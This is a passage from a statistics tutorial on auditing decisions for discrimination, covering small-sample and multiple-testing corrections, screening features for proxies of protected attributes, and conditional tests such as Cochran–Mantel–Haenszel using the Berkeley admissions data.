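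Statistics can't supply the margin. Huang and Hooker suggest taking it from regulation where possible, for example an impact ratio of 0.80, and fixing it before anyone looks at the data. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) did this when testing for a racial penalty in how language models rank job candidates. It set the margin at 0.067 places in the ranking and ruled out a penalty that large (p = 0.013). The researchers disclose that they collected extra data after seeing their first estimate, which weakens the result slightly.

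Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the company, which some would call unfair when the company isn't to blame for having a small file. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a test that instead treats the gap as tolerable until the data show otherwise. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop separate tests for certifying a violation, where the main worry is a false accusation, and for early screening, where the main worry is missing a violation. Checking training data before anyone has built a model is closer to screening, because a false alarm at that stage leads to some further investigation, while a missed gap may end up in the model.

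### Small counts

Raghavan and Kim's small firm has ten applicants of each sex and five hires in total, so the expected count is only 2.5 hires per sex, well below the guideline of 5 for the chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test doesn't rely on the chi-squared approximation. It keeps the row and column totals fixed and calculates the exact probability of every possible table with those totals if hiring were unrelated to sex. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all tables no more likely than the observed one.

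Five people can be hired from 20 applicants in 15,504 ways. Of these, 5,400 give jobs to three men and two women, and another 5,400 to two men and three women. Every other split is less likely, so the p-value for the actual result is 1. If all five hires had been men, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.03, while chi-squared would give 0.01 and overstate the evidence.

An exact calculation does not make up for a lack of data. In this firm the only possible p-values are 1, 0.30 and 0.03, so the result would be significant at the 5% level only if all five hires were of the same sex. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC suggests looking at a longer period, or at the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere.

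### Many tests at once

Auditors have good reason to run more than one test, because a gap at one stage of hiring may not show up in the overall result. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5% of people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But at the shortlisting stage for mid-salary jobs, the impact ratio was 0.786, with a p-value below 0.001.

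Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an auditor compares ten pairs of groups at each of 20 branches, which makes 200 tests. If group and outcome are unrelated everywhere, about ten of the tests will be significant at the 5% level. An audit that reported only those ten would appear to show strong evidence of discrimination.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 200, or 0.00025. This keeps the probability of one or more false alarms at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are related to each other. The 15-point gap in the loan file, with a p-value of 0.000003, would still be significant. However, the correction misses many real but moderate gaps, especially in small groups.

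The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the share of false alarms among the results that the auditor flags. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with its rank times 0.05 / 200. The last p-value in the list that is below its threshold marks the cut-off, and the auditor flags it and everything ranked above it. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented set of 200, where all the others exceed their thresholds:

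| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Below threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.00025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00040 | 0.00050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00090 | 0.00075 | No |
| 4 | 0.00095 | 0.00100 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00400 | 0.00125 | No |

The auditor flags the first four results, including the one at rank 3, because rank 4 is the last to fall below its threshold. The Bonferroni correction would flag only the first. On average, no more than 5% of the flagged results will be false alarms, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

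*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used this correction on 4.2 million job applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened with online games. Across all applications, every racial group had an impact ratio above 0.80. The paper then tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the z-score for the gap was at least 1.96. Of 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% met both conditions before the correction and 10.6% after it. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, so most of those results could have been due to chance.

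Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer. That argument holds only if the regulator had a reason to pick the employer other than its low p-value. Someone who picks the worst of 200 results has in effect run 200 tests, even if the report mentions only one.

### How chance inflates scores for many categories

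A column of 50 random district codes would get a higher information gain than the protected attribute in the loan file. For any two unrelated columns, the average gain in a file of N people is roughly:

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N × ln 2) bits

Here r and c are the numbers of categories in the two columns. For a protected attribute with two values and a yes-or-no decision, the formula gives 0.0007 bits with 1,000 applicants, which hardly affects the loan file's observed gain of 0.016 bits. With 100 applicants it gives 0.007 bits, nearly half the observed gain.

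To allow for this, the auditor can convert the chi-squared thresholds into bits. With 1,000 applicants, the 5% significance threshold is about 0.003 bits for a two-value column and 0.048 bits for a 50-category column. The protected attribute's information gain is nearly six times its threshold, while a typical random 50-category column scores below its own. If some categories are too rare for the formula to be reliable, the auditor can shuffle the column a thousand times and count how often the shuffled version scores at least as high as the original.

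The impact ratio has a similar problem when there are many groups, because it compares each group with the one that had the highest approval rate. If six groups of 100 applicants all have an underlying approval rate of 50%, chance alone will, on average, spread their observed rates from about 44% to 56%. The lowest group's impact ratio would then be about 0.78, which is below the four-fifths threshold even though the lender treated everyone alike.

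In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe making this mistake in an early draft. They compared the spread in a language model's scores across six groups with the difference between two runs on the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random values is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so chance alone would produce a ratio nearly that large.

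### Comparing the measures on data with a known amount of discrimination

Žliobaitė tested several measures on artificial data, where the true amount of discrimination was known. Each dataset had 10,000 people with random scores and random group membership. To create 50% discrimination, for example, Žliobaitė rearranged group membership among half the people so that the highest scores went to the favoured group. The top scorers in the whole dataset then received the positive decision. Žliobaitė varied the size of the groups and the share of positive decisions, averaged 100 runs for each setting, and checked how closely each measure matched the true level.

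Information gain understated medium levels of discrimination and did not show which group was worse off. When 90% of people belonged to the protected group and 90% of decisions were positive, it was close to zero even at the maximum level of discrimination. The simple gap in rates was also small in that setting. If every refusal falls on the protected group, 89% of its members still get a positive decision, compared with 100% of the others, so the gap is only 11 points. Information gain is 0.016 bits, by coincidence the same as in the loan file, and the impact ratio of 0.89 passes the four-fifths rule.

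The ratio measures varied widely with the size of the groups and the share of positive decisions. When positive decisions were rare, they could indicate severe discrimination when there was almost none. Žliobaitė advises against ratios and information gain, and recommends the normalised difference, which divides the gap by the largest gap possible with the same number of positive decisions. In the loan file, the largest gap would occur if all 440 approvals went to group B, giving rates of 73.3% and 0%. The actual gap is 15 percentage points, so the normalised difference is 15 / 73.3, or 0.20.

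The simulation was likely to favour the normalised difference. Žliobaitė had proposed that measure earlier, and the artificial data define discrimination as a share of the worst possible case, which is close to what it calculates. Someone in the protected group might care more about an 11-point higher risk of refusal than about how close the lender came to the maximum. The case against using information gain to measure the size of a gap is stronger, because it doesn't show which group is worse off and its scale is curved, which are drawbacks under any definition of discrimination. The ratio is still worth reporting, since enforcement agencies use it, as long as the rates appear beside it.

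### What to report

For the loan file, a complete result fits into a few lines:

*The lender approved 140 of 400 applicants in group A (35%) and 300 of 600 in group B (50%). The gap is 15 percentage points (95% interval 8.8 to 21.2) and the impact ratio is 0.70 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.82). A chi-squared test without Yates's correction gives p = 0.000003.*

Readers can recalculate everything else from the counts. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap, but the interval for the ratio shows that an underlying ratio slightly above 0.80 is still compatible with the data. The p-value can't show this, and an auditor who wrote only "fails the four-fifths rule" would hide it.

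*Same Model, Different People* gives a practical reason to check whether a gap's interval includes the cut-off. It repeated audits of the same models under different numerical settings, allowing a maximum gap of 5 points. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the 95% interval included that cut-off, and in none of the 43 where it did not. The verdicts drew on overlapping records and the researchers made the comparison after the fact, so the exact proportions may not carry over to other audits.

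If the auditor ran other tests, the report should also give their number and the correction used, as well as any margin and the date the auditor set it.

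## Screening input features for proxies

After comparing outcomes between groups, an auditor also needs to know which other features reveal group membership. The auditor scores every feature against the protected attribute, ranks the scores, and reads the table of counts behind each high score before deciding whether to treat the feature as a proxy. Reading the tables takes longer than computing the scores, which takes seconds, but a single score can't show which values of a feature indicate group membership or how many people have those values.

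### An example from census data

Weerts and colleagues screened the Adult dataset for proxies by scoring six features against sex and race using mutual information (information gain). The dataset is an extract from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to test fairness methods. It covers 48,842 people, and the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Feature | Score with sex | Score with race |
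|---|---|---|
| Relationship to householder | 0.271 | 0.017 |
| Marital status | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| Occupation | 0.099 | 0.012 |
| Type of employer | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Education | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Native country | 0.002 | 0.094 |

Relationship has the highest score with sex, and native country has the highest with race. The counts for relationship show where its score comes from:

| Relationship | Women | Men | Share of men |
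|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 | 99.99% |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 | 23% |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 | 55% |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 | 54% |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 | 53% |

The values "husband" and "wife" apply to 22,047 people, or 45% of the file, and correctly indicate sex for all but four of them. "Unmarried" is a weaker predictor of sex, and the other three values predict it poorly.

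For native country, Weerts and colleagues pick out Laos because all 23 people born there are in the category "Asian or Pacific Islander". That category makes up only 3% of the file, so chance could hardly explain this result, although they question its statistical significance because the number is so small. The small number does leave the underlying share among people from Laos uncertain, and it could be as low as about 88%. The value also identifies only 23 people and accounts for less than 0.002 of native country's score of 0.094.

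Weerts and colleagues expect courts to treat the two features differently. In EU law, direct discrimination through a proxy seems to require more than a statistical link. The link between being a wife and sex is almost certainly strong enough, because a wife would be in a different category if she were not a woman. The EU's Court of Justice has already held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin, but using native country could still be indirect discrimination.

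### The scale of a score

The mutual information scores that Weerts and colleagues report are not rescaled, since the counts above give 0.2716 nats for relationship and sex. Weerts and colleagues describe the measure as running from 0 for independent variables to 1 for interchangeable ones, and remark that none of their scores is close to 1, but the entropy of the sex and race columns keeps every score well below that. The sex column's entropy is 0.635 nats, which is the highest possible score with sex, so relationship removes 43% of the uncertainty about sex, not 27%. The race column's entropy is about 0.55 nats, so native country removes about 17% of the uncertainty about race.

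Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, rescale mutual information by dividing it by the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the feature and the group taken together. They want a perfect proxy and the group to predict each other, so if only the last digit of a postcode reveals race, they count that digit as the proxy and not the whole postcode. Dividing by the joint entropy lowers the score of any feature that also contains a lot of unrelated information.

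The same table of relationship and sex can therefore produce very different scores:

| Measure | Score for relationship and sex |
|---|---|
| Mutual information in nats | 0.27 |
| Mutual information in bits | 0.39 |
| Share of the uncertainty about sex removed | 0.43 |
| Mutual information divided by the average of the two entropies | 0.26 |
| Mutual information divided by the joint entropy | 0.15 |
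| Cramér's V | 0.65 |

An auditor who applies one measure's cut-off to another could easily clear a feature that reveals the sex of nearly half the people in the file.

### Where to set the cut-off

*A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (Criado, Ferrer and Such, 2020) describes an automatic check designed for people without technical training. It flags a feature as a possible proxy if its normalised mutual information with a protected attribute reaches 0.6. For outcomes, it combines the four-fifths rule with a chi-squared test at the 5% level.

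On the Adult data, the check found that women, Black people and people from Nicaragua, among others, were disproportionately unlikely to have a recorded income above $50,000. On the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 people and 20 attributes, it found that foreign workers were disproportionately unlikely to count as good credit risks. The researchers had exempted age in both cases because they considered its use lawful. All the violations they report concern outcomes rather than proxies.

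Criado and colleagues listed relationship as a protected attribute, so their check never tested it as an input. The Adult result therefore doesn't show that the check can detect a proxy such as relationship. If the check had tested it, the feature would have passed. Criado and colleagues used scikit-learn's normalised score, which now divides by the average of the two entropies by default. That gives 0.26, less than half the cut-off. Dividing by the geometric mean instead gives 0.28.

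With the default scaling, no feature with the same spread of categories as the relationship column could have failed. That column has an entropy of 1.49 nats, more than twice the sex column's 0.635. Even if its six categories revealed everyone's sex, the score would be 0.635 divided by the average of 0.635 and 1.49, or 0.597. Yet a model may rely heavily on such a feature. When Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult data without the gender column, the tree split first on relationship.

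Statistical significance can't serve as the cut-off either. With 48,842 people, a Cramér's V of only 0.01 between two yes-or-no columns is significant at the 5% level, so nearly every feature would fail the screen.

Ranking features by their scores is safer than using the scores to pass or fail them. The share of uncertainty removed is convenient for ranking because its maximum is 1 for every protected attribute. The auditor can work down the list, opening each feature's table until the tables no longer show values that reveal the protected attribute. An obvious proxy, such as relationship in the Adult data, gives a rough idea of what a high score looks like in that dataset.

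Criado and colleagues also let users record exceptions in advance. For example, a fire service could permit a fitness test that correlates with gender if the job requires physical strength. This makes the auditor's assumptions visible to others. The check labels a proxy "inconsequential" if it finds no large gap in outcomes for the same protected attribute. The label may be wrong, because two opposite effects can hide such a gap.

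### Revealing values that few people have

Even a careful ranking can put an important feature near the bottom, because a feature's score is an average over everyone in the file. Suppose a file has 10,000 people, 2,000 of them in a protected group. One hundred people share one value of a feature, such as a rare occupation, and 96 of them are in the group, so anyone who sees that value can be almost certain of the person's group.

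If the value and the group were independent, only 20 of those 100 people would be in the group. The extra 76 people, divided by 10,000, give a covariance of 0.0076. The standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0995 for the value and √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 for the group. The correlation is therefore:

0.0076 / (0.0995 × 0.4) = 0.19

Even if all 100 people with this value were in the group, the correlation would be only 0.20, because the value identifies at most 100 of the group's 2,000 members and provides almost no information about the rest.

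Sharma proposes scoring a feature by its most revealing value instead. For each value, or each bin if the feature is numeric, the auditor calculates the share of people with that value who belong to the group. The highest share becomes the feature's score, which is 0.96 in the example above. Since a few people can produce a high share by chance, Sharma uses the lower end of an interval around that share.

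The feature counts as a proxy if the score reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

π is the group's share of the whole file, and B is how many times higher the odds of membership must be for people with that value. In the example, the odds of membership in the whole file are 2,000 to 8,000, or 1 to 4. If the auditor sets B at 19, the odds among people with the value must be at least 19 to 4, so the group must make up at least 19/23 of them, or 0.826.

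Sharma adjusts the threshold to the size of the group because a fixed share would treat groups unequally. Suppose the auditor flagged a value as a proxy only if at least 95% of the records with that value belonged to the group. The value would have to multiply the odds of membership by 19 for a group that makes up half the file, but by about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so the auditor would rarely find a proxy for a small minority. Fixing the factor B at 19 lowers the threshold for that minority to 37%.

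### How the test compares with other measures

Sharma compared the test with five existing measures on artificial data. Each file had 10,000 records, and 20% of people belonged to the group. In one feature, the "smooth ramp", the share of group members rose steadily with the feature's value. In another, the "local pocket", the share jumped within a tenth of the records in the middle of the range. A third was a yes-or-no feature with one value that only 1% of people had. Two features unrelated to the group served as controls.

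The table shows results at a strength of 100, where the most revealing part of each feature multiplied the odds of group membership by 100. AUC is the probability that a random group member ranks above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Distance correlation is a variant of correlation that can detect curved relationships.

| Measure | Smooth ramp | Local pocket | Rare value |
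|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group members in the most revealing part | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Mutual information | 0.315 | 0.147 | 0.014 |
| Cramér's V | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Pearson correlation, ignoring the sign | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Pearson correlation and AUC barely detected the pocket where the group was concentrated, because the group was equally scarce on both sides of it. Mutual information and Cramér's V still detected it. All five measures gave low scores for the rare value.

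The experiment's design favoured the new test. Sharma set each feature's strength by the share of group members in its most revealing part, which is exactly what the test measures. This pocket also coincided with one of the test's ten bins. At a strength of 19, if the pocket had begun half a bin later, two bins would each have had about 48% group members, well below the 83% threshold, and the test would have missed it. Sharma acknowledges the problem and suggests overlapping bins, although these require a stronger correction for multiple testing.

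The Adult data gives a more realistic comparison. With B at 19, the test flagged "husband" for men and "wife" for women. It also flagged work in private households, an occupation with 242 people, 94% of them women, even though its mutual information with sex is only 0.004. For race, the test flagged birth in Jamaica or Haiti as revealing that a person is Black, and birth in any of nine other countries and territories as revealing that a person is Asian or a Pacific Islander. Being born in the United States has higher mutual information with the Asian and Pacific Islander group than any of those nine, because it applies to 90% of the file and makes a person less likely to be in that group. Laos would also have passed the threshold, but Sharma excluded values with fewer than 30 people.

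Some of the other results are harder to defend. The test flagged the Dominican Republic as a proxy for "other" race, although only 20% of the people born there belong to that category. It passed the category for people living with a husband or wife, although 89% of its 22,379 members are men. An auditor should care about that category too, since a model could use it as a proxy for sex for nearly half the people in the file. The most revealing value and the average score detect different problems, so it makes sense to calculate both.

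The choice of B is a matter of judgement. Sharma suggests comparing each feature with ones that practitioners already accept, such as credit scores. This would make decisions consistent but also tie the threshold to lenders' current practice. Sharma's employer, the lending company Upstart, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. However, anyone can check the formula and the Adult results, because the calculations are simple and the data is public.

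### Proxies made of several features

All of these scores look at one feature at a time, so they can miss features that reveal a group only in combination. Suppose a river divides a city, and a lender records which side each applicant lives on and which side they work on. The 400 applicants in group A all work on the side where they live, while the 600 in group B all cross the river:

| Home and workplace | Group A | Group B |
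|---|---|---|
| Lives north, works north | 200 | 0 |
| Lives south, works south | 200 | 0 |
| Lives north, works south | 0 | 300 |
| Lives south, works north | 0 | 300 |

Half of each group lives in the north and half works there, so each feature scores zero on its own, but the two together reveal every applicant's group. Weerts and colleagues give a more realistic example, a boys' school that later admitted girls. Attendance is only a weak sign of a person's sex, but anyone above a certain age who attended the school must be a man.

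An auditor who suspects such a combination can add a column for it and score that column. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 30 features form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. Making so many comparisons also makes false alarms likely.

Another way to screen for proxies is to train a model that predicts the protected attribute from all the features together. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, measure the model's success by its balanced error rate. This is the average of the two groups' error rates, so a large group can't dominate the result, and guessing gives a rate of 0.5.

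They connect this error to the four-fifths rule. In the loan file from the earlier sections, the lender approved 35% of group A and 50% of group B. Someone who guessed "group B" for every approved applicant and "group A" for every refused one would be wrong about 35% of group A and 50% of group B, for a balanced error of 0.425. In general, guessing this way gives a balanced error of 0.5 minus half the gap in approval rates.

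Now let β be the approval rate of the disadvantaged group. For the impact ratio to be 0.80 or less, the other group's rate must be at least β / 0.8, or 1.25β, which makes the gap at least β/4. Any decisions that breach the rule therefore allow someone to guess the group with a balanced error of at most:

1/2 − β/8

For the loan file, with β at 0.35, this is 0.456. If the best possible prediction from the features has a higher error than that, no model that uses only those features and approves 35% of group A can breach the rule. An auditor could in principle give this assurance before anyone trains the lender's model.

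The assurance depends on the approval rate. If a stricter model approved only 2% of group A, the limit on balanced error would rise to 0.4975, which is almost impossible to distinguish from guessing. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows more generally that decisions can have a balanced error close to 0.5 and still breach any limit on the impact ratio. The assurance also depends on the quality of the prediction, because a weak model may miss a combination of features that the lender's model later uses.

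Feldman and colleagues tried the method on three datasets with three fairly simple types of model. Data that passed their test never led to a breach of the four-fifths rule in those models. However, they had removed all features with unordered categories, because their method for repairing data needs values it can rank. Their test on the Adult data therefore didn't include the relationship feature, the strongest proxy for sex.

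Weerts and colleagues recommend predicting the protected attribute with the same type of model that the organisation plans to use. The check can then detect the same kinds of pattern as that model. The auditor should measure the error on people whose records were not used in training, since a flexible model can memorise individuals.

Datta and colleagues note that, given enough features, one can expect to predict any protected group. A strict limit on how well the features may predict the group would therefore rule out most models. It is more useful to compare how well all the features together predict the group with how well the best single feature does. If all the features together do much better, the auditor knows that combinations matter and can look for them.

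### Searching for rules

An auditor can't tell from an accurate prediction which combination of features made it possible. In *Proxy Attribute Discovery in Machine Learning Datasets via Inductive Logic Programming*, Gonçalves, Gouveia and colleagues use a form of machine learning that produces readable if-then rules, such as "if relationship is husband, then sex is male". Their tool learns rules from a sample of the records and checks them against the whole dataset.

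The tool keeps a rule only if it passes three minimum values. Recall is the share of the group that the rule identifies. Precision is the share of people matching the rule's conditions who really belong to the group. Coverage is the share of the whole file that the rule correctly places in the group. The researchers tested ten datasets, and the number of proxy relations depended heavily on these settings:

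| Minimum recall, precision and coverage | Relations found | Datasets with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 90%, 15% | 7 | 2 |
| 15%, 85%, 10% (default) | 15 | 4 |
| 10%, 80%, 5% | 26 | 5 |
| 5%, 80%, 2.5% | 83 | 8 |

One advantage of the rules is that nobody has to choose bins for numeric features. In exam results from a US fire department, the tool found that 94% of candidates with a combined score above 79 were white. An earlier study had missed this because it divided the scores at 70.

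The tool also found rules with more than one feature. In the Adult data, one rule predicts that people born in the United States with a bachelor's degree are white, with a precision of 92%. Since 85.5% of all people in the file are white, the two features together only about double the odds. The default minimum precision is 85%, so a rule that labelled everyone white would pass without using any features.

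Other settings exclude rules that the auditor needs. "Wife" predicts sex correctly in 99.9% of cases, but it covers only 14% of women and 5% of the file, so the default minimums for recall and coverage exclude it. Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to low coverage. An auditor who uses it should compare each rule's precision with the group's share of the file, as in Sharma's threshold, and search separately for rare values.

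### Deciding what to do with a flagged feature

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test for discrimination. Most lenders first read through the list of features to find protected attributes and anything without an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They then look for features that correlate highly with a protected attribute.

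According to a former regulator, lenders often sort features into red, yellow and green lists. They ban red features from their models and analyse yellow ones further. Green features have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, but they may still reveal something about group membership, as credit scores do. A feature's colour therefore reflects the lender's justification for using it as well as the strength of its association with group membership.

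The lists don't specify how strong a correlation has to be. One lawyer complained of "no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators, and an engineer took this to mean that any reasonable method would do. At many lenders, model builders can't see applicants' race or ethnicity, so a separate team has to do the screening. At some firms, the builders learn that they must change the model but don't see the analysis that explains why.

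Removing a red feature is simple but discards any legitimate information it contained. Sometimes the auditor can remove only the revealing part. Datta and colleagues suggest taking the gender indicators out of the relationship feature, for instance by merging "husband" and "wife" into "spouse". Merging them reduces the feature's mutual information with sex from 0.272 to 0.120 nats. The merged feature still reduces uncertainty about sex by 19%, because 89% of the spouses in this file are men.

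Feldman and colleagues propose changing a numeric feature so that its values have the same distribution in every group. In their invented example, women average 550 on a test and men 400, with standard deviations of 100 and 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive a new score of 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), the AI Fairness 360 software toolkit includes this method. However, the lender must know each new applicant's group to make the change, and using that information would itself mean treating people differently because of a protected attribute.

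Sharma proposes an "adjuster" that needs group membership only during its own training. For each person, it calculates a correction from the other features and adds it to the proxy. It is trained to lower the share of group members in the part of the proxy that most reveals membership, with a penalty for large corrections.

On artificial data, the adjuster reduced that share by 35% to 72%, and every feature that had counted as a proxy then passed the test. Sharma also measured how much the original feature improved a model's predictions compared with dropping it. For strong predictors, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of that improvement. It kept 39% to 137% for weak predictors, but the original improvement was so small that these percentages mean little.

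Sharma repeated the experiment on 2018 census survey data from California, using a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Having no high-school diploma indicated membership in the category "some other race", at a much lower setting of B = 3. Dropping education reduced the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjuster avoided between 51% and 89% of that loss, depending on how strongly it changed the feature. Adding random noise to education also hid the group, but removed nearly all of the feature's value to the model. The adjuster clearly did better than noise, although dropping education altogether lowered AUC by less than 0.01.

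These tests can't detect whether the lender's model could undo the adjuster's correction. The correction depends only on the other features, which the model also receives, so a flexible enough model could work it out, subtract it and recover the original proxy. To check for this, the auditor can predict the protected attribute from all the features together, once with the original column and once with the adjusted one. If the second prediction is just as accurate, the adjustment has hidden the proxy from the one-feature test without removing it from the data.

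## Controlling for other factors, and the difference between association and cause

An auditor who finds a gap in approval rates will usually want to know whether group membership affects the lender's decisions. Chi-squared, information gain and correlation can't show this, because they measure only the association between two columns. The usual next step is to control for another factor, which means comparing people who are alike on it. This can make the gap disappear, or reveal one that isn't visible in the totals. But it doesn't establish the cause, and researchers disagree about which factors an auditor should control for.

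### How splitting the data changes the result

Suppose the lender in the loan file offers two products, and product 1 is easier to get.

| Product | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 90 of 150 (60%) | 270 of 450 (60%) |
| Product 2 | 50 of 250 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Both | 140 of 400 (35%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |

Within each product, the two groups have the same approval rate, so chi-squared and information gain are both zero. The overall gap of 15 points arises because 62.5% of group A applied for product 2, compared with 25% of group B.

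This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in the combined data disappears or reverses when the data is split into subsets. A small change to the numbers would produce a reversal. If the lender had approved 99 of group A's applications for product 1 (66%) and 60 for product 2 (24%), group A would have had a higher approval rate than group B for each product but a lower rate overall (40% against 50%).

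Product accounts for the whole gap in decisions between the groups, but a model could still use it as a proxy for group, because product has a Cramér's V of 0.375 with group and 0.395 with the decision.

Splitting the data can also reveal a gap. In the next table, another lender has two branches that treat the groups in opposite ways.

| Branch | Group A approved | Group B approved | Chi-squared |
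|---|---|---|---|
| North | 150 of 250 (60%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 20 |
| South | 100 of 250 (40%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 20 |
| Both | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0 |

A chi-squared of 20 has a p-value of about 0.000008, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap at either branch. An auditor who tested only the combined file would find no association. The northern branch's preference for group A would not help members of that group who applied in the south.

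### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known real example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined 12,763 applications for autumn 1973. The university admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If it had admitted the same total number of applicants but at equal rates for men and women, it would have admitted 277 more women. The chi-squared statistic for the difference is 110.8.

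Individual departments made most of the decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. They set aside the 16 of 101 departments that had no women applicants or no refusals. Four of the remaining 85 admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a total shortfall of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a total shortfall of 64 men.

The shortfall of 277 women resulted from where people had applied. Women made up almost two-thirds of applicants to English but only 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering, and they tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. Across the 85 departments, the correlation between men's share of applicants and the admission rate was 0.56.

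Bickel and colleagues then calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted them at its overall admission rate. The total was 1,433, but the departments admitted 1,493. This excess of 60 women gives a chi-squared of 8.55 and a p-value of 0.003, so the comparison shows a small bias in favour of women after correcting for department. They repeated the calculation for 1969 to 1972 and found no significant difference in either direction.

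The researchers used "bias" for an association too strong to attribute to chance, and "discrimination" for decisions influenced by an applicant's sex when it was irrelevant. To infer discrimination from bias, they had to assume that men and women applying to the same department were equally qualified, which they didn't test because of the practical difficulties. They also looked for explanations outside the figures, and thought one department's shortfall of women was probably caused by a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom turned out to be men.

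### Conditional tests

A conditional test checks for an association among people who are alike on some other factor. Each group of similar people, such as the applicants to one department, is called a stratum. Bickel and colleagues' corrected calculation is now known as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) test. The University of Toronto's *Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data* gives counts for six of the largest departments, enough to show how the test works.

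| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women expected | Difference | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | 69.6 | +19.4 | 17.2 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 15.8 | +1.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | 208.0 | −6.0 | 0.8 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | 127.4 | +3.6 | 0.3 |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | 98.9 | −4.9 | 1.0 |
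| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | 22.0 | +2.0 | 0.4 |

The test adds up the differences across departments, squares the sum, and divides by the total variance:

CMH = (Σ (O − E))² / Σ V

For each department, the variance V is the product of the two row totals and two column totals, divided by n²(n − 1), where n is the number of applicants. The differences add up to about 15.4 and the variances to 154.7, so the statistic is 1.5, with one degree of freedom and a p-value of 0.22. Without the split by department, chi-squared for the same 4,526 applicants is 92.2.

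An auditor could instead add up the six separate chi-squared values, which gives 19.9 with six degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.003. The two results differ because the CMH test detects a gap that runs in a consistent direction, while the sum detects a gap in any department, whichever sex it favours. Here nearly all of the sum comes from department A, where women had the higher admission rate.

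At the two bank branches, group A received 25 more approvals than expected in the north and 25 fewer in the south. These differences cancel out, so the CMH statistic is zero, even though the groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points at each branch. *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for the statistics program SAS, warns that the test has low power when the association runs in opposite directions in different strata. SAS also offers the Breslow–Day test, which checks whether the odds ratio is the same in every stratum. Here the odds ratio is group A's odds of approval (approvals divided by refusals) divided by the other group's. It is 2.25 in the north and 0.44 in the south, and the Breslow–Day statistic is 40, far too high to be due to chance.

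Conditional mutual information is the average information gain within the strata, weighted by the share of people in each. In the loan file, controlling for product reduces the information gain from 0.016 bits to zero. At the two branches, it rises from zero to 0.029 bits. Information gain can't be negative, so opposite gaps don't cancel out in the average, and the measure detects the problem at the branches.

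Partial correlation removes the part of a correlation that runs through a third column. If A is the group, Y the decision and P the product, the formula is:

r(AY given P) = (r_AY − r_AP × r_PY) / √((1 − r_AP²)(1 − r_PY²))

In the loan file, r_AP × r_PY is 0.375 × 0.395, or 0.148 (ignoring signs). This equals the original correlation between group and decision, so the partial correlation is zero. Partial correlation can control for numbers such as income without sorting them into bands, but it assumes that the relationships are linear and the same for everyone. At the two branches it gives zero, as the CMH test does.

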